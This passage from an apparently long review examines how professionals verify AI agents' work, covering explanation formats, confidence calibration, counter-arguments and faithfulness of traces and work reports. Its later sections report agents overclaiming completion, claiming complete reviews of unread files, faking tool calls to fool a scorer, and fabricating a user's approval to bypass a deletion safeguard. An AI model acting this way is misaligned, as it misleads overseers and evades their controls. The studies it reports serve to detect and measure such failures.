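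Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on AI above hallucination as a concern. The study calls for experiments that vary the reasoning, citations and confidence shown to senior and junior analysts.

### Which evidence analysts keep

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) compared four styles of explanation with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, who classified simulated security alerts. Participants were right 65% of the time with a confidence display, 71% with a prose rationale, 78% with statements of what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82% with a confidence display they could expand for reasons. Novices tended to over-trust the prose. Rajhans, who works for a security vendor, included no condition without explanations and did not report accuracy separately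 for right and wrong recommendations, so the higher scores don't show that participants were better at rejecting bad advice.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a field study of an agent introduced at a university's security centre, where most of the analysts were students with paid operational duties. The agent looked up suspicious addresses in several databases, identified the device involved and drafted a report. At first, it presented the database results as text. Analysts were unwilling to rely on this text even when it was correct, and they used the agent on only three tickets in roughly the first four weeks.

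The researchers then made the software capture a screenshot of each source page. Because the language model handled only text and could not produce these images, an analyst could see what the database had returned without repeating the search. Over the next two months, analysts used the agent on 105 tickets and kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of them. The researchers did not test the change in a controlled experiment, and analysts' growing familiarity with the agent may also have increased use.

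Across all 108 tickets, six analysts kept some or all of the agent's text in 91%, but its verdict in only 67% and its recommendation in 69%. They could use the agent's searches and still reach a different conclusion. For example, the agent was often uncertain about an unusual type of connection that analysts knew was ordinary on a network full of students' own devices.

That separation is promising, but Banstola and colleagues had no independent check of who was right. The screenshots may have helped analysts overrule bad verdicts, or they may only have made the reports easier to file.

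### Financial analysts and auditors

More information can also make professional analysis worse. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) studied financial analysts who gained access to an AI platform from the data company FactSet. Their reports became richer, but their forecasts became relatively less accurate when they had a lot of information to process. The signals in AI-assisted reports were as informative about companies as before, which suggests that the problem was how analysts used them. The study did not vary which intermediate results analysts saw, so it can't show whether a few well-chosen figures would have avoided the problem.

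Auditors sometimes discount good advice because of how it was produced. In an experiment described by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), auditors assessed a client's aggressive valuation assumption with advice from a specialist. The specialist's conclusion was always the same, and the researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI. Gies College of Business (2026) reports that auditors who felt their own AI skills were inadequate defensively discounted high-quality AI-based advice. Learning that AI was involved could change how auditors used the advice, even though it didn't help them judge whether this particular conclusion was right.

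A persuasive explanation can lead people to trust an agent too much. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an agent that could depart from a fraud-detection model's verdict and explain why. The agent's coherent explanations encouraged misplaced confidence, but they were not evidence of better judgement.

A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that tested such displays with working intelligence analysts. The phishing trial is probably the nearest substitute, since phishing analysts also look for rare threats among mostly harmless material. But they can settle most cases from a single email, while an intelligence assessment may combine many uncertain reports, so an early mistake can affect more of the later analysis.

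## Assumptions, gaps, doubts and counter-arguments

Logs and intermediate results contain evidence of many errors, but the professional has to know where to look. An agent can also report directly where its work might fail, by disclosing assumptions, gaps, doubts and counter-arguments.

| Disclosure | What the agent reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A choice it made without instruction | "I left out 150 loans with no recorded income. Including them raises the estimated loss from €1.4 million to €2.0 million." |
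| Gap | Information it looked for and did not find | "I found a draft of the supply contract but no signed copy." |
| Doubt | How likely the answer, or part of it, is to be wrong | "Pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis, at about 60%." |
| Counter-argument | The best case against the answer | "The patient has no fever and both ankles are swollen, which fits heart failure better." |

Reporting assumptions and gaps matters most for errors that don't show in the finished work, because readers would otherwise have to work out for themselves what is missing. An analyst who sees a default rate of 7.1% has no reason to suspect that 150 loans are missing, and a lawyer who reads a summary of a contract may assume the contract was signed. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, readers noticed a missing step only 39% of the time.

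### An earlier model from uninhabited vehicles

The idea that an agent should report its own uncertainty is older than language models. Researchers who studied people in charge of several drones or robots developed the *situation-awareness model of agent transparency*. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The model sets out three levels of information that an agent can give its operator, as *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes:

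1. The agent's goals, intentions and proposed actions ("Send drone B to the harbour").
2. The reasoning behind them ("It is the nearest one with enough fuel").
3. The outcomes it projects, and how uncertain they are ("It should arrive in 12 minutes, but the wind could delay it").

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* compared three levels of transparency in an agent that recommended a main plan and a second-best plan for each mission.

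Transparency has usually helped operators accept good advice from automation and reject bad advice, although some studies found no benefit and one found that it made people agree with the automation too readily. Most studies also found that the extra information shortened decision times or left them unchanged.

But the three levels may not be equally useful. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked people to choose the best vehicle for a series of missions, with automated advice. Some participants also saw how confident the automation was. Transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate, but confidence information did not. This may be because operators can check an explanation against the fuel gauge or the map, whereas they can use a confidence figure only to decide how careful to be.

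### Assumptions in an agent's plan

Many agents now write a plan before they start work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people find faults in it. Each of 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error that carried over into the draft. One lacked an essential step, one had a wrong step, and one had irrelevant steps.

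Participants first judged whether the work was ready to use. They then answered one of these sets of questions, or none, and gave their final verdict:

- *Assumptions.* They chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking from a short list or in their own words.
- *What if.* They chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- *Both*, one after the other.

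Over-reliance was lowest in the group asked about assumptions and highest in the group asked what-if questions. That difference was statistically significant, and its reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. No other difference in over-reliance was significant, including the one between the assumptions group and the group that answered no questions. The experiment therefore shows that asking about assumptions led to less over-reliance than asking what-if questions, but not whether either is better than asking no questions.

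A second analysis in the paper appears to contradict the first. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues estimate accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both sets of questions, 52% for no questions and 58% for what-if. This order is the exact reverse of the raw results. People are also more accurate on the faulty tasks in this analysis, but less accurate on them in the raw results. The statistical model may simply have counted errors as correct judgements and correct judgements as errors, in which case the adjusted figures would support the raw ones. Until someone confirms this, the result deserves caution.

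Ghosh and colleagues suggest that assumptions are easier to examine because they are already present in each step, whereas what-if questions require people to imagine a different course of events and follow it through. Participants asked only about assumptions also reported the lowest mental demand, significantly lower than those who answered both sets of questions. In separate interviews, one person began with only a vague impression of a draft. When asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and saw that it relied on information missing from the source material.

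People's preferences were again a poor guide to what reduces over-reliance. Participants rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance.

Participants in the experiment had to look for assumptions, which is more demanding than reading a list of them. But a language model had written the multiple-choice options, so participants often only had to recognise an assumption that was already there. The closest test of a plain list is the display of requirements and assumptions for the web-browsing agent described earlier. Some participants used it to find errors, but it did not lead people to catch more errors overall.

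### Gaps

Suppose an agent recommends a dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body, and that it looked for a recent kidney test in the patient's record and found none. If the agent reports the missing test, the doctor can order one, whereas a general doubt about the dose would leave the doctor to work out what is wrong. Either report would make the doctor think an error is more likely, but reporting the missing test also makes the dose much easier to check.

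There is little evidence on how people respond to reported gaps. *More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) compared uncertainty from limits in an AI's knowledge with uncertainty from randomness in the data. Stating either kind made people rely on the AI's predictions less than stating none, and uncertainty from randomness had the larger effect.

Professionals need to respond differently to uncertainty from missing knowledge and uncertainty from chance. More research can reduce the first, but it can't show which of two similar borrowers will default. An agent that reports "70% confident" in both cases doesn't tell the professional whether more research could help. Relying less on a prediction is an improvement only when the prediction is wrong, so these results don't show that either statement led to better decisions.

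### Doubts

The simplest way for an AI agent to express doubt is in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often.

A language model's answer usually contains several claims, and some may be much less certain than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail makes it more useful. They divided 192 people without medical jobs into four groups of 48 and gave them eight difficult medical questions, with answers from GPT-4o-mini that were right half the time. One group was shown no uncertainty. The other three were shown it as a single figure for the whole answer, a figure for each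 step of the reasoning, or shading on each word. Everyone could open the linked sources or search the web.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Final answers correct | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

None of the three displays made people significantly more accurate. Word-by-word shading significantly increased agreement with the AI, apparently whether the AI's answer was right or wrong.

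Uncertainty figures for each step had a different side effect. Participants who saw them opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. The figures were meant to show people where to check, but they apparently satisfied some participants that they didn't need to. One wrote that they hadn't verified because "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information".

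The lack of benefit is most likely because the figures were poor. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical methods without selecting for quality, and they note that models often give high confidence figures for wrong answers. The word-level figures are also flawed because they come from the probability the model gave to each word, which can be low when a synonym would fit equally well, even if the fact itself is certain. Each level of detail also used its own method and visual design, so the experiment can't show the effect of detail alone.

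An agent's expressions of doubt may still be useful if they lead people to check its work. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) argues that cues such as "I'm not sure…" motivate people to verify an agent's answer. It reports an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, which found positive effects on the user's experience.

People who checked the agent's explanation reported trusting and relying on the agent less afterwards than those who checked its sources, although they found the process more seamless. This is a little surprising, since explanations raised trust in several experiments described earlier. People who already have a doubt may read an explanation more critically. But trust and reliance were self-reported, so these results don't show which kind of check exposed more errors.

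### When a confidence figure helps

A confidence figure is *calibrated* if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, 80% of the answers the agent marks as 80% certain should be correct. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient for people to take the figures at face value.

Suppose that an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 120 are wrong. It could mark every one of them as 88% certain. That would be perfectly calibrated, and it would be no help in choosing which outputs to check. A second agent with the same error rate marks 800 outputs as 95% certain and 200 as 60% certain, and is also calibrated. Its errors are then distributed like this:

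| Stated confidence | Outputs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 800 | 40 |
| 60% | 200 | 80 |

A professional who checks only the 200 doubtful outputs will look at two-thirds of the errors with a fifth of the work. In the earlier example, a one-hour check was worthwhile if the chance of error was above 6.25%. By that rule, the professional should check the 60% group and skip the 95% group.

Using an agent's confidence figures to decide which outputs to check fails when those figures are too high. If outputs marked 95% are right only 80% of the time, the professional will not check work that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The figure is then worse than no figure, because without it they would have gone by the overall error rate and checked everything.

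The professional also has to respond appropriately to the figure, as physicians seem to have done with the traffic light in the trial described earlier. That signal came from models other than the one giving the advice, which may have made it better at exposing that model's mistakes.

Even a good confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show which part might be wrong. A lawyer could use such scores to decide which of ten memos to check first, but not which paragraph to check.

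### The case against the answer

Palod and colleagues tested a more specific counter-argument in the false-trust experiment introduced earlier. They recruited 125 high school graduates in five groups of 25 and gave each person eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI, DeepSeek-R1, had answered four of them wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

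One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments on both sides. A language model wrote the two-sided arguments, with up to 250 words on why the answer might be right and up to 250 on why it might be wrong.

Palod and colleagues report the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of all judgements that were correct. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from these two:

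wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the group that saw only the answer, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538, or about 53%.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
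| Arguments on both sides | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

The paper also directly reports acceptance rates for wrong answers of 54.2% with the answer alone, 54.0% with a trace and 46.9% with arguments on both sides. These differ slightly from the calculated rates.

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support the distinction they draw between reasoning traces and two-sided arguments. They conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative, and that two-sided arguments were the only format that truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A purely persuasive trace would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by about the same amount, but the traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by two points or not at all. People who saw traces also judged the same number of answers correctly as people who saw two-sided arguments.

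The two formats seemed to help in different ways. Traces led people to accept more right answers but not to reject more wrong ones, as did the step-by-step explanations shown to radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues. Two-sided arguments improved both acceptance of right answers and rejection of wrong ones by about seven points. All of these differences are uncertain because each group made about 200 judgements. Even if those judgements were independent, a rough 95% interval for either format's gain in accuracy over the answer alone would run from −3 to 16 points.

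If the differences are real, the better format depends on how often the agent errs and how much harm an error does. If 100 of an agent's 1,000 answers were wrong, people shown two-sided arguments would catch about 8 more of the wrong answers than people shown traces, but they would also reject about 75 more of the right ones. Two-sided arguments would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A missed cancer or a misquoted statute might do that much harm, but a clumsy sentence in an internal summary wouldn't.

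Results also varied with what participants knew. When they thought they could solve a problem given more time, they judged 64% of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47% with the answer alone. These participants are probably the closest match to a professional who could redo an agent's work but doesn't have the time. When participants said they already knew the solution, they did better with the answer alone, judging 80% correctly compared with 62% with two-sided arguments. That comparison probably involves few judgements, since the researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve. Even so, objections may make people who are already right doubt themselves.

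The model had to write a case against every answer, including the right ones, and some of these cases were weak. Its case against the AI's correct solution to a calculus problem listed possible slips, such as forgetting a factor of one half, without showing that the AI had made any of them. That kind of objection could be raised against any solution, so by the Bayes test it carries no information. A useful objection would point to a specific flaw, such as a line in the solution that doesn't follow or a symptom that the diagnosis can't explain.

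Participants liked the one-sided argument best. In 83% of cases, they said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% for two-sided arguments and 57% for the trace. But they also accepted the most wrong answers with the one-sided argument, and a different model had written it after the AI had answered.

### Counter-arguments for people who trust too much

If objections can unsettle people who are right, an agent might do better to raise them only when someone is likely to accept too much of what it says. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with doctors diagnosing fictional patients and lay people answering science questions.

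Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The doctors' AI was right 71% of the time, slightly less often than the doctors working alone (74%).

When doctors disagreed with the AI, their trust in it strongly predicted whether they would accept its diagnosis, right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, they switched to its diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When it was right, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

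In the main test, participants saw a counter-explanation whenever their trust was above 8. It gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong, in the form "I believe bronchitis is the correct diagnosis, but it is possible that…". At these moments, over-reliance fell by 10% to 23% across the doctors and two groups of lay people, and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 8% to 20%. All these changes were statistically significant. Explanations supporting the AI's answer, shown only when trust was low, reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%. But the doctors' accuracy fell when these explanations appeared on every case.

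Some of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In another test with lay people, a ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance, even though it gave them no new information.

Only 20 doctors took part in each condition. The comparison covers only the moments when people reported high trust. A counter-explanation can itself change how much someone trusts the AI later, so those moments may not have been alike in the two groups. Participants also learned the right answer after every case, which rarely happens in a clinic or a law firm.

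Outside an experiment, an agent would also have to know how much the person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating this from previous cases, and all five were poor at identifying moments of high and low trust. Adjusting what the agent shows to each person's trust also raises an objection of principle, because two doctors reading the same patient's file would see different doubts about the diagnosis, and the more sceptical one might never learn of a reason the agent could have given.

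### When every answer carries a doubt

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested showing the counter-argument every time, which helped less than showing it only when trust was high. With an overconfident AI, lay people did worse at moments of high trust if they always saw counter-arguments than if they never saw any. The researchers suggest that people examine counter-arguments less closely when they always appear, but did not measure how closely people read.

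Constant hedging would fail the Bayes test even if people read every word. An agent that begins every answer with "I'm not sure, but…" can only make readers more cautious about all of its answers. If it is right nine times out of ten, readers will apply most of that caution to correct answers.

How much uncertainty an AI should show is hard to establish by experiment. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high levels of uncertainty information. They recommend a moderate level, but the evidence for it is weaker than the recommendation suggests. Both the moderate and high levels improved participants' understanding of the AI and their mental load, the two factors linked to appropriate reliance. The high level fell short only in how transparent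 the AI seemed, which had no significant link to reliance.

A long list of assumptions divides attention in a similar way, because an analyst with time to check only a few may miss the one that would change the conclusion. The analyst is much more likely to check that one if the agent sorts the list by how much each assumption affects the result, as in the example of the missing loans.

A system can also base the doubts it raises on the AI's own work. In their last experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced the simulated AI with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which attempted each science question ten times and gave the majority answer. Its confidence was the share of attempts that gave that answer. When a participant's trust was high, the system showed the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer, if there was one. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with this system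 and 56.4% without it.

If all ten attempts agreed, the participant saw no objection. Suppose at least one attempt disagrees on 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, and 10% of answers are wrong. An answer with an objection then has a 23% chance of being wrong, compared with 3% for an answer without one. If the model made the same mistake in all ten attempts, the participant would still see no objection.

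## Whether the agent's account is true

An agent's stated assumptions and doubts help a professional only if they are true. An account is faithful if it matches what really happened, whether or not the work is correct. An agent that wrongly drops unpaid invoices from a total and says so has made a mistake but described it faithfully. An agent can also reach the right total and misdescribe how it got there.

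### Three accounts of the same work

Readers can easily confuse three kinds of account. The table shows what each might contain in the earlier invoice example, in which the agent left out unpaid invoices.

| Account | Who writes it, and when | What it might contain | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software log | The surrounding software, as each tool call happens | The filter "status = paid" | It may not show why the agent chose the filter |
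| Reasoning trace | The model, before it answers | "Open invoices may be cancelled, so I'll leave them out" | The model may omit what really influenced it |
| Work report | The model, after the work | "I included every 2025 invoice and checked the total" | The model may describe work it never did |

The log is usually the best evidence of what the agent did, but it contains only what the software captured. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a program to check its code and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files checked and indicated that no fixes had been applied, and the agent reported "All clean". Later checks found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. The log was accurate, but it lacked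 the lines that could have shown whether the code was clean, because the agent had filtered them out.

A log deserves more trust than the agent's word only if the agent cannot write to it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) recounts an extreme case in which OpenAI agents under test hacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI platform. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to alter them. The evaluator METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

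### Influences missing from the trace

Researchers often test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours answer B. If the model then wrongly chooses B, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In an early demonstration in 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that biases in prompts distorted models' step-by-step reasoning without being mentioned in it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that models trained to reason at length also left hints unmentioned.

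More recent work compares the trace with the answer the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six types of hint. In 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested, it mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its traces and none of its answers.

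Someone who reads only the answer and explanation from a model like GPT-OSS-120B would miss an influence that the trace reveals. But a small gap between trace and answer isn't necessarily a good sign, because a model that mentions the hint in neither place has no gap. Some models may also have chosen the wrong answer without the hint.

Measured faithfulness rates depend heavily on the grader. Two automated methods in *Lie to Me* put overall faithfulness at 69.7% and 82.6%, and they differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appeal to the user's opinion. Models were also less faithful about this kind of social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules.

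Newer models' traces can still omit this kind of influence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted the model's answers, but the traces gave reasons that looked independent of it. The shift showed up across many answers, so someone reading a single trace would have been unlikely to spot it. On this test, Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but its traces were less open about the opinion's influence.

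Professionals apply the same pressure when they tell an agent what they suspect. Suppose a doctor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an agent is right on 80%, and that their errors are independent. If the two agree, the chance that they are right is

(0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 90%

Now suppose the agent sees the doctor's opinion first and adopts it in half of the cases where it would have disagreed. It then agrees with the doctor 90% of the time when the doctor is right and 60% of the time when the doctor is wrong, so their agreement is worth much less:

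(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 78%

An agent's reasoning might look equally independent whether or not a doctor's opinion influenced it. The doctor can avoid this problem by asking for the agent's view before giving their own.

### Reports of work that the agent did not do

Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports, taken from real conversations between developers and coding agents, against the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), they found at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the records supported. They did not put a claim in either category merely because the agent had not tested it.

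They also classified 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, for example by saying that a task was complete or a fix worked. In other cases, agents misreported what they had observed, credited a result to the wrong piece of work, or presented a guess about the cause of a problem as established.

Many of these claims were hard to doubt because they appeared beside genuine work. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the requested change never arrived. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version.

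*Beyond fabrication* (2026) draws a similar distinction for research papers written by AI agents. A reported number may be invented, or it may be a real result reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. An invented number won't be in the log, but a misattributed one will, and finding it there may reassure a reader who doesn't check which experiment it came from.

An agent can give a false account of its work without intending to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report as a mismatch between the report and the record of the work. By that definition, if an agent departs from the task and clearly says so, its report is still faithful.

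Users complain about false reports too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies 679 (10.3%) of the failures it collected as cases of an agent misrepresenting its actions. One user found that an agent had missed one of 15 files it reported updating. People mostly post about things that go wrong, so these figures don't show how often agents misreport.

Comparing a report with the log can expose most of these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the preceding log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. The same model found 60% of the unfaithful claims when they simply asked it whether it could find any.

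About one in five claims in this test were unfaithful, as calculated from the published rates. Of the claims the detector flagged, 91% were unfaithful, compared with about 3% of those it didn't flag. A professional could therefore concentrate on the flagged claims. However, the researchers judged the detector against their own annotations and tested it only on coding work, where the records are unusually complete.

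### Claims to have read everything

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents admit that a review is incomplete. They gave 12 models tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and planted defects in the files. All the files fitted within each model's working memory. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

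In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file unread.

| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| Left a file unread and admitted the gap | 152 | 77% |
| Left a file unread and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Left a file unread and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

A claim of complete review would have been true in only 366 of 775 cases (47%), even if the agents had made it in every run where they opened all the files.

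Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. But an admission gave the reader a reason to look again, which the 409 false claims did not.

Models differed widely in how often they disclosed that a review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 did so in 41% of its incomplete reviews and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4%. Agents opened more files when they were required to delegate parts of the review to other agents. But in runs where they still missed some files, they failed to disclose it 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

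The rates would probably be lower in everyday work. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Several of the models also have newer versions. The problem still matters to a lawyer who asks an agent to review every document in a company's data room, since that task is also long and repetitive.

### What the laboratories report

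AI companies now measure how often their own models give false reports. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the missing tool in 1.6% of its final answers, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol's rate of misleading final reports was four times Astra's.

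Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, measures how often the final report clearly contradicted what the model had done. This happened in 0.18% of training episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks.

These figures are far lower than those from the independent studies, but they measure different things:

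| Source | What counted as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 reports from real coding work | 37% |
| Smyth and colleagues | A false claim of a complete review | 774 incomplete reviews | 53% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | No mention that the search tool was unavailable | Tasks that normally need a search | 1.6% |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | A clear-cut contradiction between report and actions | Training episodes | 0.18% |

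Anthropic's classifier flags only obvious cases, and the episodes used to calculate its rate include some in which the model had nothing to hide. It is also simple to report that a search tool is missing, whereas an agent that reviews hundreds of files has to keep track of what it skipped. The companies' own comparisons suggest that newer models misreport less often, but a low rate on one test does not establish that the rate would be low on a long review.

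While monitoring its own staff's use, Anthropic also found a case where the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please". Someone who read only the approval field would have seen what looked like consent, but the software's record of the user's actual messages showed none. Anthropic found such attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

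### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

A correct answer doesn't show that the agent reasoned well. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The agent should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the two mistakes cancel out, so the answer is correct.

Advani analysed 10,734 reasoning traces from three small models answering questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. AI judges scored each step as correct (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and a trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning.

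Those rates probably don't apply to the agents professionals use now. The models were old and had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Advani warns that some of the conclusions may not hold for larger ones. The threshold is also strict. One wrong step out of four gives a score of 0.75, so the trace counts as flawed even if the answer didn't depend on that step.

Larger models can also skip required steps and still get the right answer. In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) used the full record of each run to score agents against a checklist of steps. One task was to add up the points older Formula One drivers scored in a particular race.

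| Model | Checklist score (of 100) | Answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | Right | Added up the points itself instead of running code, as the checklist required |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | Wrong | Followed almost every step but made reasoning errors |
| o3-mini | 25 | Wrong | Skipped the race calendar and pretended to run code |

These models are old too, and the study covered only 20 tasks. But the example shows that an agent can follow the right procedure and still get the wrong answer, or get the right answer without following the procedure, so checking one does not replace checking the other.

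If a lawyer opens a lease and confirms the end date that an agent gave, how the agent found the date doesn't matter for that answer. But it is dangerous for the lawyer to use a run of confirmed answers to decide how closely to check the next ones.

Suppose an agent values 100 companies and gets 90 right. In 30 of those 90 cases it ignores the currency column, which does no harm because every amount is in euros. An analyst who checked only the answers would put the agent's accuracy at 90%. If the next 100 companies report in dollars and the agent works the same way, its accuracy will fall to 60%.

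The analyst could discover the habit by reading the logs behind some of the right answers. A random sample of 10 of the 90 would include at least one of the 30 faulty cases about 99% of the time, but the analyst would still have to notice the missing conversion.

### When a false account can still help

Readers don't always need to know how an agent reached its conclusion. If every step of a mathematical proof is valid, the theorem is true, even if the agent guessed the result and wrote the proof afterwards. A quotation from a contract is just as useful whether the agent found it before or after forming its view, as long as the reader can find it in the contract and read the text around it. In both cases the reader can check the evidence without taking the agent's word for it.

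Some earlier experiments fit this argument. Palod and colleagues showed students two-sided arguments written by a different model than the one that had solved the problems. Those arguments could not have described how the first model reached its answers, but they may still have helped students judge the answers. The justifications that misled people in the experiment by Irons and colleagues came without the article, so readers had nothing to check them against.

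The argument fails when an agent describes its own conduct. If an agent reports that it searched every relevant database and found no contrary case, the reader has no reasoning to follow and no passage to look up. The reader has to rely on the agent's honesty and memory, and the false claims of complete reviews show how unreliable those can be. The reader needs a search record like the one described earlier for lawyers, written by the software rather than the agent.

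Much professional reasoning gives evidence for a conclusion without proving it. Suppose an agent values a flat at €500,000 and cites three similar flats that sold for about that price. The reader can confirm all three sales. If the agent chose the three nearest flats, the sales are good evidence. But if the client had mentioned €500,000 and the agent then picked three matching sales out of 40, they show very little, because a few of the 40 might have been near that price even if the flat were worth €400,000.

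A diagnosis supported by real symptoms, or a legal memo supported by real judgments, can mislead in the same way. The facts the agent cites may all be true, but the reader also has to know how it chose them. A log of all 40 sales would let the reader look at the 37 the agent left out.

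## When the information arrives

An accurate account of an agent's choices can come too late to change them, or too early for the professional to see why they matter. In the earlier invoice example, the analyst could learn about the missing unpaid invoices at any of four moments.

| Moment | What the analyst sees | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | A plan that includes the step "fetch paid invoices" | Changing one word fixes the error, but the analyst has seen no data and may not notice the word |
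| During the work | A question: "Some invoices are unpaid. Should I count them?" | The analyst has to stop other work, but the question names the choice |
| At delivery | A total of €18.6 million, with a note about the filter | The agent has to repeat three steps, and the analyst already has €18.6 million in mind |
| After the analyst has recorded an estimate | The same total and note, next to the analyst's own figure of €23 million | The gap invites a closer look, but the estimate took time and could have been wrong |

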